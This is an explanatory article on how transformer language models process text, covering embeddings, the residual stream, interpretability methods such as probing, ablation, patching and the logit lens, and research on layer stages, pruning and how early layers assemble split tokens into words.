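# Stages of processing in transformer language models: from token embedding through latent reasoning to unembedding

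## What happens between reading a token and predicting the next one?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given some text. Nearly all large language models today are transformers, an architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an essay or a computer program, the model repeats this process, adding one token at a time.

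Training adjusts all the layers together, and no engineer decides what each one should do. Yet when researchers examine trained models, layers at different depths seem to perform different functions. How real this division is matters in practice because, when a model learns a skill from a few examples, which layers hold the skill may affect whether it also works in another language or on another kind of task.

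### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, an ordinary program outside the network, splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens and looks up each one's number in the vocabulary. Suppose it finds five tokens, one per word (a rarer name would be split into several). The numbers are arbitrary labels, and their size is unrelated to what the words mean. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the words "thanks for all the" the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

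The network first looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row becomes the token's starting vector. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. The row for "is" is the same wherever the token appears, so the model has to encode word order separately. The simplest way is to add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Some models instead build relative position into the attention computation.

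### What a layer adds

From here on, every layer does the same kind of thing to the vector at each position:

`h_(l+1) = h_l + update_l`

Here `h_l` is the vector as it enters layer l, and `update_l` is what the layer computes and adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and all the updates so far. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

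The update has two parts, attention and then an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, which textbooks also call a feedforward network). Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Follow it at the last token, "is":

1. Learned matrices turn the vector at "is" into a query, and the vectors at all five positions into keys and values.
2. The dot product of the query with each key gives five scores. The model divides them by the square root of the key's dimension, which keeps them from growing too large.
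3. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
4. The five value vectors, averaged with those weights, go through one more matrix, and the result joins the stream at "is".

If "France" gets most of the weight, the stream at "is" now holds information about France. Such a unit is called an attention head, and each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has 8 heads per layer, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 128. In decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, a mask sets the weight on all later positions to zero, so the stream at "France" can receive information from "capital", but not the reverse.

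The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to lengthen it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each layer has its own weights, which it uses at every position. Layer norm rescales the vector before both attention and the MLP to keep its values in a steady range. The formula above includes this rescaling in the update.

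Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there until another cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this cancelling, by adding the negative of what they read. This is useful because space in the stream is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Their outputs all share one vector, which is a large part of why these vectors are hard to interpret.

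### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, and one more layer norm, the model takes the vector at the last position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. Each row's dot product with the vector gives that token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

`p = softmax(U h)`

A toy case with two dimensions and three tokens shows the arithmetic. Let the final vector be (2, 1).

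| Token | Row of U | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.72 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| cat | (-1, 0) | -2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, here 10.24. A one-point lead in the logits therefore makes Paris about 2.7 times as probable as Rome, whatever their absolute values. The model then either picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again. Each run from input tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The model keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory, so it doesn't have to recompute those positions on the next pass.

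Since the final vector is a sum and multiplication by U is linear, the logits split into a sum as well. Say the embedding of "is" supplied (0, 0.5), a first layer added (0.5, 0.5) and a second layer added (1.5, 0). These add up to (2, 1), and the logit of 2 for Paris breaks down into 0 from the embedding, 0.5 from the first layer and 1.5 from the second. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out this decomposition for a full transformer, with one term for every attention head and every MLP. (Layer norm complicates it somewhat, and the toy model does without.)

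### One loss for the whole stack

All the matrices described so far start out with values that do nothing useful. Training changes them using a single measure, the loss. The model processes real text, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy case, the loss is 0.33 if the text continues with "Paris", 1.33 if it continues with "Rome" and 4.33 if it continues with "cat". Training averages the loss over all positions, then uses gradient descent to adjust the embedding, every attention and MLP matrix and the unembedding together, in small steps that lower the average.

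Training adjusts each layer's weights only to improve the model's final prediction. No separate loss rewards layer 5 for recognising names or layer 20 for recalling capitals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers therefore have to discover any division of labour between layers.

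### Two matrices, three stages

Many researchers divide this process into three stages. In the input stage, the embedding and the early layers combine tokens into words, names and concepts. In the middle stage, layers work mainly on those concepts and are less closely tied to the particular input tokens or the next token. In the output stage, the late layers and the unembedding turn the result into a distribution over next tokens. On the running prompt, the model would first settle what "France" and "capital" refer to, then find the city, then give the token "Paris" a high score. Jurafsky and Martin describe the change more briefly, saying that the residual stream represents the current token at the earlier layers and usually the following token at the highest. The number of stages depends partly on how one chooses to divide the process. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee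 and Tegmark (2024) hypothesise four stages across the eight models they studied, with the last two both involved in making the prediction.

Researchers identify the input and output stages by studying how trained layers behave, whereas the embedding and unembedding matrices are parts of the design, present in the code before training starts. Layer 3 and layer 30 have the same construction, no line in the code marks where one stage ends and the next begins, and experimenters using different measurements may well place the boundary differently.

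Many models, including GPT-2, use weight tying, which makes the unembedding matrix the transpose of the embedding matrix. Embedding and unembedding are still separate stages, because embedding happens before the first transformer layer and unembedding happens after the last.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers between the two matrices, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. This model cannot move information between positions, so at best it can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given "The capital of France is", it would predict from "is" alone, and "Paris" would have the same probability as after any other "is". Despite its name, the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding, because an exact inverse would return the input token rather than predict the next one.

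### Four tools for looking inside

Most claims about what a given layer does rest on one of four methods, and each has a characteristic way of misleading.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. To learn whether a layer distinguishes praise from complaint, they collect its vectors for sentences of both kinds, fit the classifier and test it on new sentences. A probe can find only the distinctions that researchers chose to label. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on vectors with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. A flexible enough probe may also learn the task by itself. Ferrando and colleagues describe one check, which is to scramble the labels and train again. If the probe still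 does well, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

Ablation means removing a component and measuring what gets worse. In the toy model, deleting the second layer leaves the vector (0.5, 1), and Rome overtakes Paris by 0.55 to 0.33. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot give. Deleting the first layer is harder to interpret. If the second layer's output stays the same, the final vector is (1.5, 0.5) and Paris slips only from 0.72 to 0.71. But the second layer takes its input from the stream and may depend on what the first layer put there. If the second layer then adds nothing, the final vector is (0, 0.5) and Paris falls to 0.27. The drop from 0.72 to 0.71 is the first layer's direct effect on the output, and the further drop to 0.27 comes from its influence on the second layer.

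In real models, ablation can also make a component look more or less important than it is. Setting its output to zero can give later layers inputs unlike any they receive in normal use, so some of the damage may come from those unusual inputs rather than from losing what the component does. Substituting the component's average output is less disruptive. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair, and the small drop in performance then understates how much the component normally does.

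Patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from a different run. Sharkey and colleagues, who treat ablation as a special case of patching, give an example with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the output of some component, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that differs between the prompts. By repeating this over layers and positions, the experimenter can map where the country or the city affects the answer. Patching cannot detect what the two prompts share, so the choice of the second prompt limits what the experiment can find. Here both answers are cities, so the swap cannot reveal which component determines that a city should come next. Ordinary patching also lets the change run through all later layers, so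 it measures a total effect. A refinement, path patching, restricts the change to chosen connections to separate the direct effect from the rest.

The fourth tool, the logit lens, comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last. After the toy model's first layer, for instance, it gives Rome 0.55, Paris 0.33 and cat 0.12, the same result as deleting the second layer. A Northeastern University course page shows an example for "Miles Davis plays the". The top token at successive depths is "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" again, and finally "trumpet". *interpreting GPT* reports that in GPT-2 the earliest layers often give nonsense or a word that is merely the right part of speech, and that a fairly good guess tends to form around the middle layers.

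It is not obvious why the lens works, because training does not require intermediate vectors to make sense under the unembedding. A model could compute exactly the same function but rotate the vector at each layer, and the lens would return gibberish. The post suggests two reasons why this doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer adds to a shared stream, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work, and Ferrando and colleagues report that it fails to give plausible predictions on some models. A variant known as the tuned lens inserts a small trained transformation before the unembedding. It decodes more accurately but is a less faithful guide to when the model has finished its computation.

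The lens also misses information that does not yet resemble an output token. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 reads a passage in which "when people say plasma" occurs twice, cut off just before the second "plasma". The model predicts the word correctly, but under the lens the word ranks low until the last few layers. The information must have been in the model all along, or there would have been nothing to copy. The lens misses it because it measures only a vector's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. The Jacobian lens, a more recent method from Anthropic, tries to include those indirect effects.

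## What shows that a model's layers fall into stages?

Before neural networks became the standard way to process language, engineers usually chained separate programs together. One labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and later ones worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether a transformer trained as a whole solves these problems in the same order, from its early layers to its late ones. They studied BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words.

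### An order inside BERT

For each of eight labelling tasks, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes while keeping BERT's own weights fixed. One probe saw only the embeddings, the next also saw layer 1, and so on up to all 24 layers of the larger BERT. Let `gain_l` be the improvement in score when layer l becomes visible. Then

`expected layer = sum(l × gain_l) / sum(gain_l)`

with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose a probe scores 80 from the embeddings, 90 once it sees layer 1 and 95 once it sees layer 6, with no other changes. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 6 × 5) / 15, or about 2.7.

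The results matched the order of the engineers' chain. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and then coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). A 12-layer BERT showed the same general order.

These averages don't show that the place where a model "does" a task can move by several layers depending on the measure, even with the model and task held fixed. When a probe could draw on every layer and learn how much weight to give each, it relied mostly on layers 9 to 20, but for many tasks the largest gains in the cumulative test came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attribute this gap to easy cases, which a probe can guess from shallow statistics long before the model resolves the hard ones. The averages also don't show that the embeddings alone gave the right part of speech for 89% of words. Information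 about meaning was harder to locate than grammar because it was spread across nearly the whole network.

Individual sentences sometimes don't follow this order. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first label Toronto as a place. After they identify Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changes to an organisation, meaning the sports team. A supposedly later step appears to have corrected an earlier one.

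BERT does not write text from left to right, so this study could not reveal an output stage like that of a modern language model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence of one by inspecting individual neurons in models of 16 to 64 layers. Many early neurons responded to the last piece of a split word, such as the "ing" in "Trend|ing". Middle neurons often responded to something more abstract (one fired on numbers only when they counted people), and some late neurons helped to complete a word that the model had begun writing. They called the early step de-tokenization and the late one re-tokenization. The models used an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret, and Elhage and colleagues described their account of the layers as very preliminary.

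### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues tested whether a model's layers fall into stages by deleting individual layers and swapping adjacent ones. Deleting, or ablating, a layer means setting its update to zero. Swapping two layers reverses their order but keeps their weights. The 2025 revision of the study covers sixteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For every layer, the researchers ran the altered model on a million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

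Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often the most probable token is the right one. Changes to the early and final layers did the most damage, and removing the first layer was catastrophic for benchmark performance.

Some of this pattern would appear even if every layer did the same kind of work, so the fragile input end, robust middle and fragile output end don't necessarily correspond to three stages. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, predicted from the residual formula alone that deleting shallow layers should hurt more than deleting deep ones. Deleting a layer also disturbs the later layers that read from the residual stream, and a shallow layer has more of these after it. Deleting the final layer hurts because no later layer can compensate for its absence.

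The first layer contains attention, so its output can depend on earlier tokens as well as the current one. Lad and colleagues' remark that it depends only on the current token, which would make it a kind of second embedding, therefore cannot be literally true. The remark would hold for the first MLP if it received the embedding directly, and it may be roughly right for tokens whose first-layer attention adds little.

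The swaps are more informative about the middle layers. They test whether adjacent layers must run in a fixed order. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared what each layer wrote to the residual stream before and after a swap. In their second stage, an MLP moved one place earlier wrote something closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own, so it had partly taken over that layer's job. Roughly halfway through both models, this flexibility dropped sharply and the MLPs' outputs became nearly orthogonal to those of their neighbours, which suggests more specialised work. Lad and colleagues take this change as the border between their second and third stages. In the later half, however, attention heads became more redundant in GPT-2 XL and more distinct in Pythia.

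*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the stream in five of seven major open-source models, which complicates both operations. Suppose layer 21 cancels half of what layer 20 writes. Deleting layer 20 may then do little harm, because layer 21 has less to cancel. Deleting layer 21 leaves an excess that the model normally removes, so neither deletion would cleanly measure how much the layer contributes.

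### A signature for each stage

The case for stages therefore depends more on several other measurements that change with depth than on the deletion curve. Lad and colleagues propose four stages and offer separate evidence for each.

The first stage is called detokenization, after the 2022 proposal. It is marked by local attention, meaning that heads draw heavily on nearby tokens, as a model would need to do to assemble words and names from their pieces.

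In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds up information about meaning. The evidence comes from a probe on the Word-in-Context task, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about savings. Across the model families, the probe's accuracy rises gradually, peaks around the middle layers and then declines. The decline means that the later layers either overwrite the word's sense or encode it in a form the probe cannot detect, since accuracy would level off if the model only accumulated information.

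Prediction ensembling, the third stage, turns these features into candidate next tokens. The researchers applied the logit lens at each layer and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution:

`H = -sum(p × log p)`

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over tokens. It is 0.95 when Paris has probability 0.33, Rome 0.55 and cat 0.12, and 0.64 when Paris has 0.72, Rome 0.27 and cat 0.01. In the real models, lens entropy falls in the later layers as the number of prediction neurons grows. Prediction neurons are MLP neurons whose output raises the scores of a particular set of tokens.

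"Ensembling" refers to how these neurons combine. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the final token ends in "-ing", using the activations of neurons that promote or suppress such tokens. Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and occasionally better than the model's own top-1 accuracy. This is consistent with many neurons each contributing weakly to the prediction, although a probe with more inputs tends to do better anyway.

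Near the end, prediction neurons become less common, and suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber them. MLP outputs also grow and are largest in the final layers of all sixteen models. Lad and colleagues originally named this fourth stage residual sharpening.

They tested the sharpening idea by repeating layers. In one version, they chose a block of five adjacent layers and had the model run each one twice in a row before going on to the next. Repeating a block from the later half consistently lowered the entropy of the final output compared with the unaltered model, and did so more than repeating an earlier block. This shows that late layers can sharpen a distribution, but a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer. It matters, then, that models with repeated layers at about 80 to 90% of their depth also did better on benchmarks. (Other researchers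 repeat middle layers in the hope of better reasoning, which is a separate experiment.)

A final piece of evidence comes from comparing layers' representations, which doesn't require identifying what each layer does. Centered kernel alignment measures how closely two layers agree on which inputs are similar, even if the layers use different coordinates. When Lad and colleagues applied it to every pair of layers, using the last token of passages from the Pile, the similarities formed blocks of neighbouring layers, as they should if the layers fall into stages. But adjacent layers in a residual network differ by only one update, so some similarity between neighbours is guaranteed, and only a fairly abrupt edge between blocks is evidence of a boundary.

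### Two, three or four?

Other researchers divide the same layers by intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies locally. A curled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study of five language models whose internal vectors each contain 4,096 numbers. The vectors' intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten, and it peaked in the middle layers. At that peak, probes recovered syntax and meaning more easily and surface features of the text less easily. The peak did not appear in untrained models or on random text, so it reflects something the models learned about language, not just their architecture.

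Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, describe two phases on this basis, in which a model builds up complex features until the peak and then gradually refines them into a next-token prediction. They compared six language models with brain recordings from people listening to podcasts. The layers that best predicted the recordings lay 40 to 70% of the way through the model, whereas next-token prediction, read out at each layer through a fitted map, kept improving until the last layer. Across the six models, a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.88 with how well it predicted fMRI signals. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a middle layer holds only a rough version of the final prediction.

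The schemes line up roughly as follows.

| Four stages (Lad and colleagues) | Main signature | Three stages | Two phases (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Attention to nearby tokens | Input | Building features |
| Feature engineering | Word-in-Context probe climbs to its peak | Middle | Building features, up to the dimension peak |
| Prediction ensembling | Lens entropy falls, prediction neurons multiply | Late middle and output | Refining towards the next token |
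| Residual sharpening | Suppression neurons dominate, MLP outputs are largest | Output | Refining towards the next token |

The third row is awkward because, if prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the model, as the swap analysis suggests, assigning all of it to the output stage would make half the model "late layers". It seems more plausible that the stages overlap, with some neurons already promoting tokens while other parts of the same layer still compute with concepts. Lad and colleagues write that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average.

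Some independent evidence supports separating the fourth stage from the third. Joshi (2025) studied several open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark across many academic subjects, and found a "confidence correction phase" in the upper layers, where the models adjusted their confidence after settling on an answer. The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* likewise renames the last stage "residual calibration". It also calls the four stages a "hypothesis", where an earlier abstract called them a "framework". "Hypothesis" seems the better word because the boundaries between stages depend on the measurement.

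The two-, three- and four-stage schemes all describe the same overall progression, from the particular input tokens to something more abstract and then to the particular output token. They differ mainly in how finely they divide the beginning and the end.

### Why the middle can lose a layer

A model that still works without any one of its middle layers might not need those layers, or might have several layers that can do the same work. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, provide a way to tell these apart. They grouped the layers of four newer models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, into adjacent pairs and removed every combination of up to six pairs (up to four in the largest model). They tested about 53,000 pruned models, counting versions with and without a repair step. For each, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss,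 which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

In each model, three to five pairs were critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. These were usually the first pairs, which extends the finding about early layers to newer models. Among the remaining pairs, removing two that were close together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This extra damage shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. It remained when Su and colleagues replaced the missing layers with their average updates, so it came from the lost computation and not just from the disruption to later layers of a missing input.

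When one layer is removed, its neighbours seem able to do much of what it did, but removing several together causes severe damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing even the least harmful six pairs, 12 of its 32 layers, raised perplexity from 13.7 to 84.2. With linear maps fitted to replace the missing layers, the best achievable perplexity was 35.1. Linear maps can apparently imitate some of what these layers do to ordinary text, but a lot of it is too complex for them.

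This redundancy is compatible with stages, and perhaps even expected if they exist. If a stage consists of many layers doing overlapping work, the model should tolerate losing one layer better than if each layer did a unique step.

### Does reasoning survive too?

The middle layers' tolerance is weak evidence about reasoning, because few of these tests require it. Lad and colleagues used three benchmarks besides next-token prediction. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ARC-Easy consists of simple school science questions, and in LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage. A model can do well on all of them with good recall and a good sense of what usually comes next.

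A damaged model can also keep high next-token accuracy while doing much worse on longer problems. Suppose an answer needs 20 tokens that must all be right, and the intact model gets every one. If a damaged model gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the answer 36% of the time. At 72% per token, it completes the answer about 0.1% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent and a model can sometimes recover from one.

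Gromov and colleagues did measure mathematics. Their method finds a block of n layers whose removal should matter least, by computing the angle between the vector x entering the block and the vector y leaving it, at the last token:

`d = arccos(x · y / (|x| |y|)) / π`

They remove the block with the smallest average d, then optionally "heal" the model with a small amount of further training on ordinary text. These blocks are usually deep in the network, where successive layers change the stream's direction least, but exclude the final layer, which changes it a lot.

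Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat until Gromov and colleagues had removed about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45 to 55% in the Llama 2 family, and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Llama 2 70B instead got worse with any amount of pruning. The researchers suggest that shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge and deeper ones for more complicated computation such as mathematical reasoning.

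They also considered the explanation in the 20-token example, that GSM8K accuracy suffers because the model must write many tokens before its answer. To test this, they made pruned models write out a chain of thought on MMLU as well. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat, which counts against that explanation. However, the chain of thought lowered the unpruned model's MMLU accuracy from about 69% to about 43%, which weakens this evidence. If the written steps weren't helping the unpruned model, errors that pruning introduced into them might not lower the score.

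HellaSwag scores also fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues count it as a reasoning task, but choosing a plausible ending to an everyday scene is quite unlike working through the arithmetic in GSM8K. Both scores fell as the model's general next-token loss rose. Perhaps both tasks are sensitive to small errors in the model's probabilities, whereas an MMLU answer stays correct as long as the right letter remains more probable than the other three. If so, the GSM8K result would show that pruning easily disrupts mathematical performance, but not that reasoning happens in the deep layers.

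The larger study by Su and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, since its main accuracy score averages five multiple-choice benchmarks, none of them mathematical. The results from Gromov and colleagues are also hard to interpret because they removed mostly deep blocks, which may include both the end of the middle stage and the start of the output stage. The drop on GSM8K could therefore come from lost reasoning or from a damaged ability to turn a correct result into the right token. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to delete layers at every depth and check a calculation's intermediate results as well as its final answer.

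## How do the first layers combine tokens into words and names?

A tokenizer gives common strings their own token and splits the rest into pieces that often don't correspond to units of meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) gives both examples, along with "patrolling", which is split into "pat" and "rolling". The embedding matrix has a row for each piece but none for the whole word, so the model has to combine the pieces itself. It also has to combine the words in a name, since neither "Neil" nor "Young" alone identifies the singer. Researchers call this process token aggregation, or detokenization.

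The model combines the pieces mainly at the last one. The mask on later positions prevents the stream at "n" from receiving information from "astern", so only the last position can draw on all four pieces. Similarly, the model can do little to identify the name "Space Needle" at "Space", because the next word could be "Station".

### Detecting a combination

In its simplest form, the mechanism has three steps. GPT-2, for example, splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". First, an attention head at "iens" attends mostly to the preceding token, "sap", and copies a signal for it into the residual stream at "iens".

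Second, an MLP neuron checks for the combination. Let a be 1 if the signal for "sap" is present and 0 otherwise, let b be 1 if the current token is "iens" and 0 otherwise, and let the neuron compute

`ReLU(a + b - 1.5)`

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. With both pieces present, the neuron outputs 0.5. With only one, the sum is -0.5 and the output is 0, so the neuron does not respond to "Aliens", which GPT-2 can split into "Al" and "iens". The negative constant, or bias, is what makes this work. Without it, the neuron would output 1 for either piece alone.

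When its output is positive, the neuron adds a vector for the whole word to the stream. In the third step, later layers add what the model has learned about the thing the word or name refers to.

### How attention finds the other pieces

In the smallest GPT-2, part of the first step is visible in the weights alone. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split each first-layer attention score into separate terms for tokens and positions. The term for a pair of tokens is

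`e_i W e_j / (s_i s_j)`

where `e_i` and `e_j` are the embeddings of the current and the earlier token, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the two s values come from layer norm. Anyone can compute its numerator for every pair in the vocabulary without running the model on any text.

When the current token is "iens", head 7 scores "sap" highest in the whole vocabulary and "Al" second. When it is "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". To go beyond selected examples, Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's scores identify two-token sequences common in web text. Head 7 reached 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, while head 1, which mostly favours copies of the current token, reached 0.40. The position terms separately favour nearby tokens, so a head like head 7 tends to attend to a related token just before the current one.

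A complete word such as "table" needs no such assembly, and Kamoda and colleagues do not establish how the model switches the mechanism off. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) compared 5,571 two-token words with single-token words in a larger model, Llama 2 7B. In the first two or three layers, the second piece of a split word attended to the first far more than a complete word attended to the token before it, but in later layers it attended less. Lad and colleagues likewise found early "subjoiner" heads that link a word's last piece to its earlier ones.

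### Neurons that respond to many combinations

Real neurons are less selective than the idealised one above, which responds to only one combination. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose two words mean something different together than apart. They applied sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to one or a few neurons, to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For contrast, they used examples containing only one of the two words.

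For each term, the researchers found many single neurons that separated the two cases almost perfectly. But when they tested these neurons on a much wider range of text, each one responded to a huge variety of unrelated sequences. For example, one neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

The model can still distinguish these sequences by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each output 1 for "social security" and for thousands of other sequences, but those other sequences rarely overlap between neurons. The sum of their outputs is then 3 for "social security" and usually 0 or 1 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found roughly this in a real model, where adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly all other token combinations. This method works well for assembling words because only one two-token sequence can end at each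 position, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

It also predicts that the neurons involved should have large input weights and large negative biases, like the -1.5 in the toy neuron. Both patterns were much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. Neither result shows that the model uses these neurons to process the terms.

### Whole words at the last piece

If the early layers assemble words, the vector at a word's last token should come to represent the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in several ways, mostly in Llama 2 7B.

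The first experiment tested whether the model distinguishes words from nonwords. It used 10,000 real words of two to four tokens, and nonwords made by shuffling those tokens while keeping typical beginnings at the start and typical endings at the end. A simple classifier labelled each vector as a word or nonword according to its four nearest neighbours. At the last token, its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. The tokens up to that point also often occur together, so the 89% probably reflects the completed word and not just a familiar run of tokens.

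Next, they split single-token words into two to five pieces, so that "cats" became "ca" and "ts". Each original word has its own entry in the embedding matrix, so they could check whether the model recovered the word from its pieces. They used a version of the logit lens that compares vectors with input embeddings, since they wanted to identify the current word, not the next one. The original word was the closest match to the last piece's vector in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and at one or more layers in 93.2% of cases.

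Words that the tokenizer always splits have no embedding of their own. For these, the researchers took the vector at the last piece and inserted it into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly 64% of the time. They concluded that the model has an "inner lexicon" of whole words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. The same test suggests that this lexicon has gaps, because the model could not repeat 22.6% of the words from any layer's vector.

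Feucht and colleagues found a different sign of the same process. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. For most tokens, the probes remained fairly accurate through the early layers. But at the last token of a split word or multi-token name, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within those layers. In "Star Wars", for instance, probes should become much worse at recovering "Star" from the vector at "Wars".

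Some information about the pieces must remain, even though Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure", because Llama 2 7B reproduced all of a word's pieces from a single vector in Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test. More likely, the early layers replace the list of pieces with a code for the word, which the rest of the model can decode into pieces but a linear probe cannot.

### Testing attention and the MLP separately

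Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, designed a patching experiment to find out what each component contributes to combining tokens into words. They split single-token words in two and measured how closely the second piece's vector in the second-to-last layer matched the intact word's vector, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Some splits matched well and others badly. In Llama 2 7B, "po|or" scored 0.91 and "err|or" 0.48.

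These two splits share their second piece, "or", so any difference between them must reach that position through attention. The researchers inserted the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed run. Across 6,409 pairs, inserting the second layer's attention output moved the final vector 53% of the way from the failed run's baseline towards a successful reconstruction of the other word, a larger effect than that of any other single component. The same operation on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

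Another 6,254 pairs shared their first piece instead, such as "fo|lder", which worked, and "fo|od", which did not. In these pairs, patching the second layer's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching its MLP output closed 53%. This is good causal evidence that attention delivers the identity of the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the current one. In the pairs with a shared second piece, patching also raised how often the failed split gave the same most probable next token as the intact word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Patching from an unrelated word barely helped.

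In longer words, some information from the first piece evidently travels through the middle pieces to reach the last. When Busigin and Pinter disrupted all the middle pieces of a five-piece word at once, the match at the last piece fell by 21%. Each relay adds little depth, since the residual stream contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words, counting the first layer as 0.

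All twelve models in the study showed the same division of labour, but at different depths. For two-piece words, the six models with rotary position encoding, which builds relative position into attention, needed 1 to 5 layers. The five that add a learned vector for each absolute position, including GPT-2 XL, needed 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can find the previous token in a single step only if it has direct access to relative positions, but they have not tested this.

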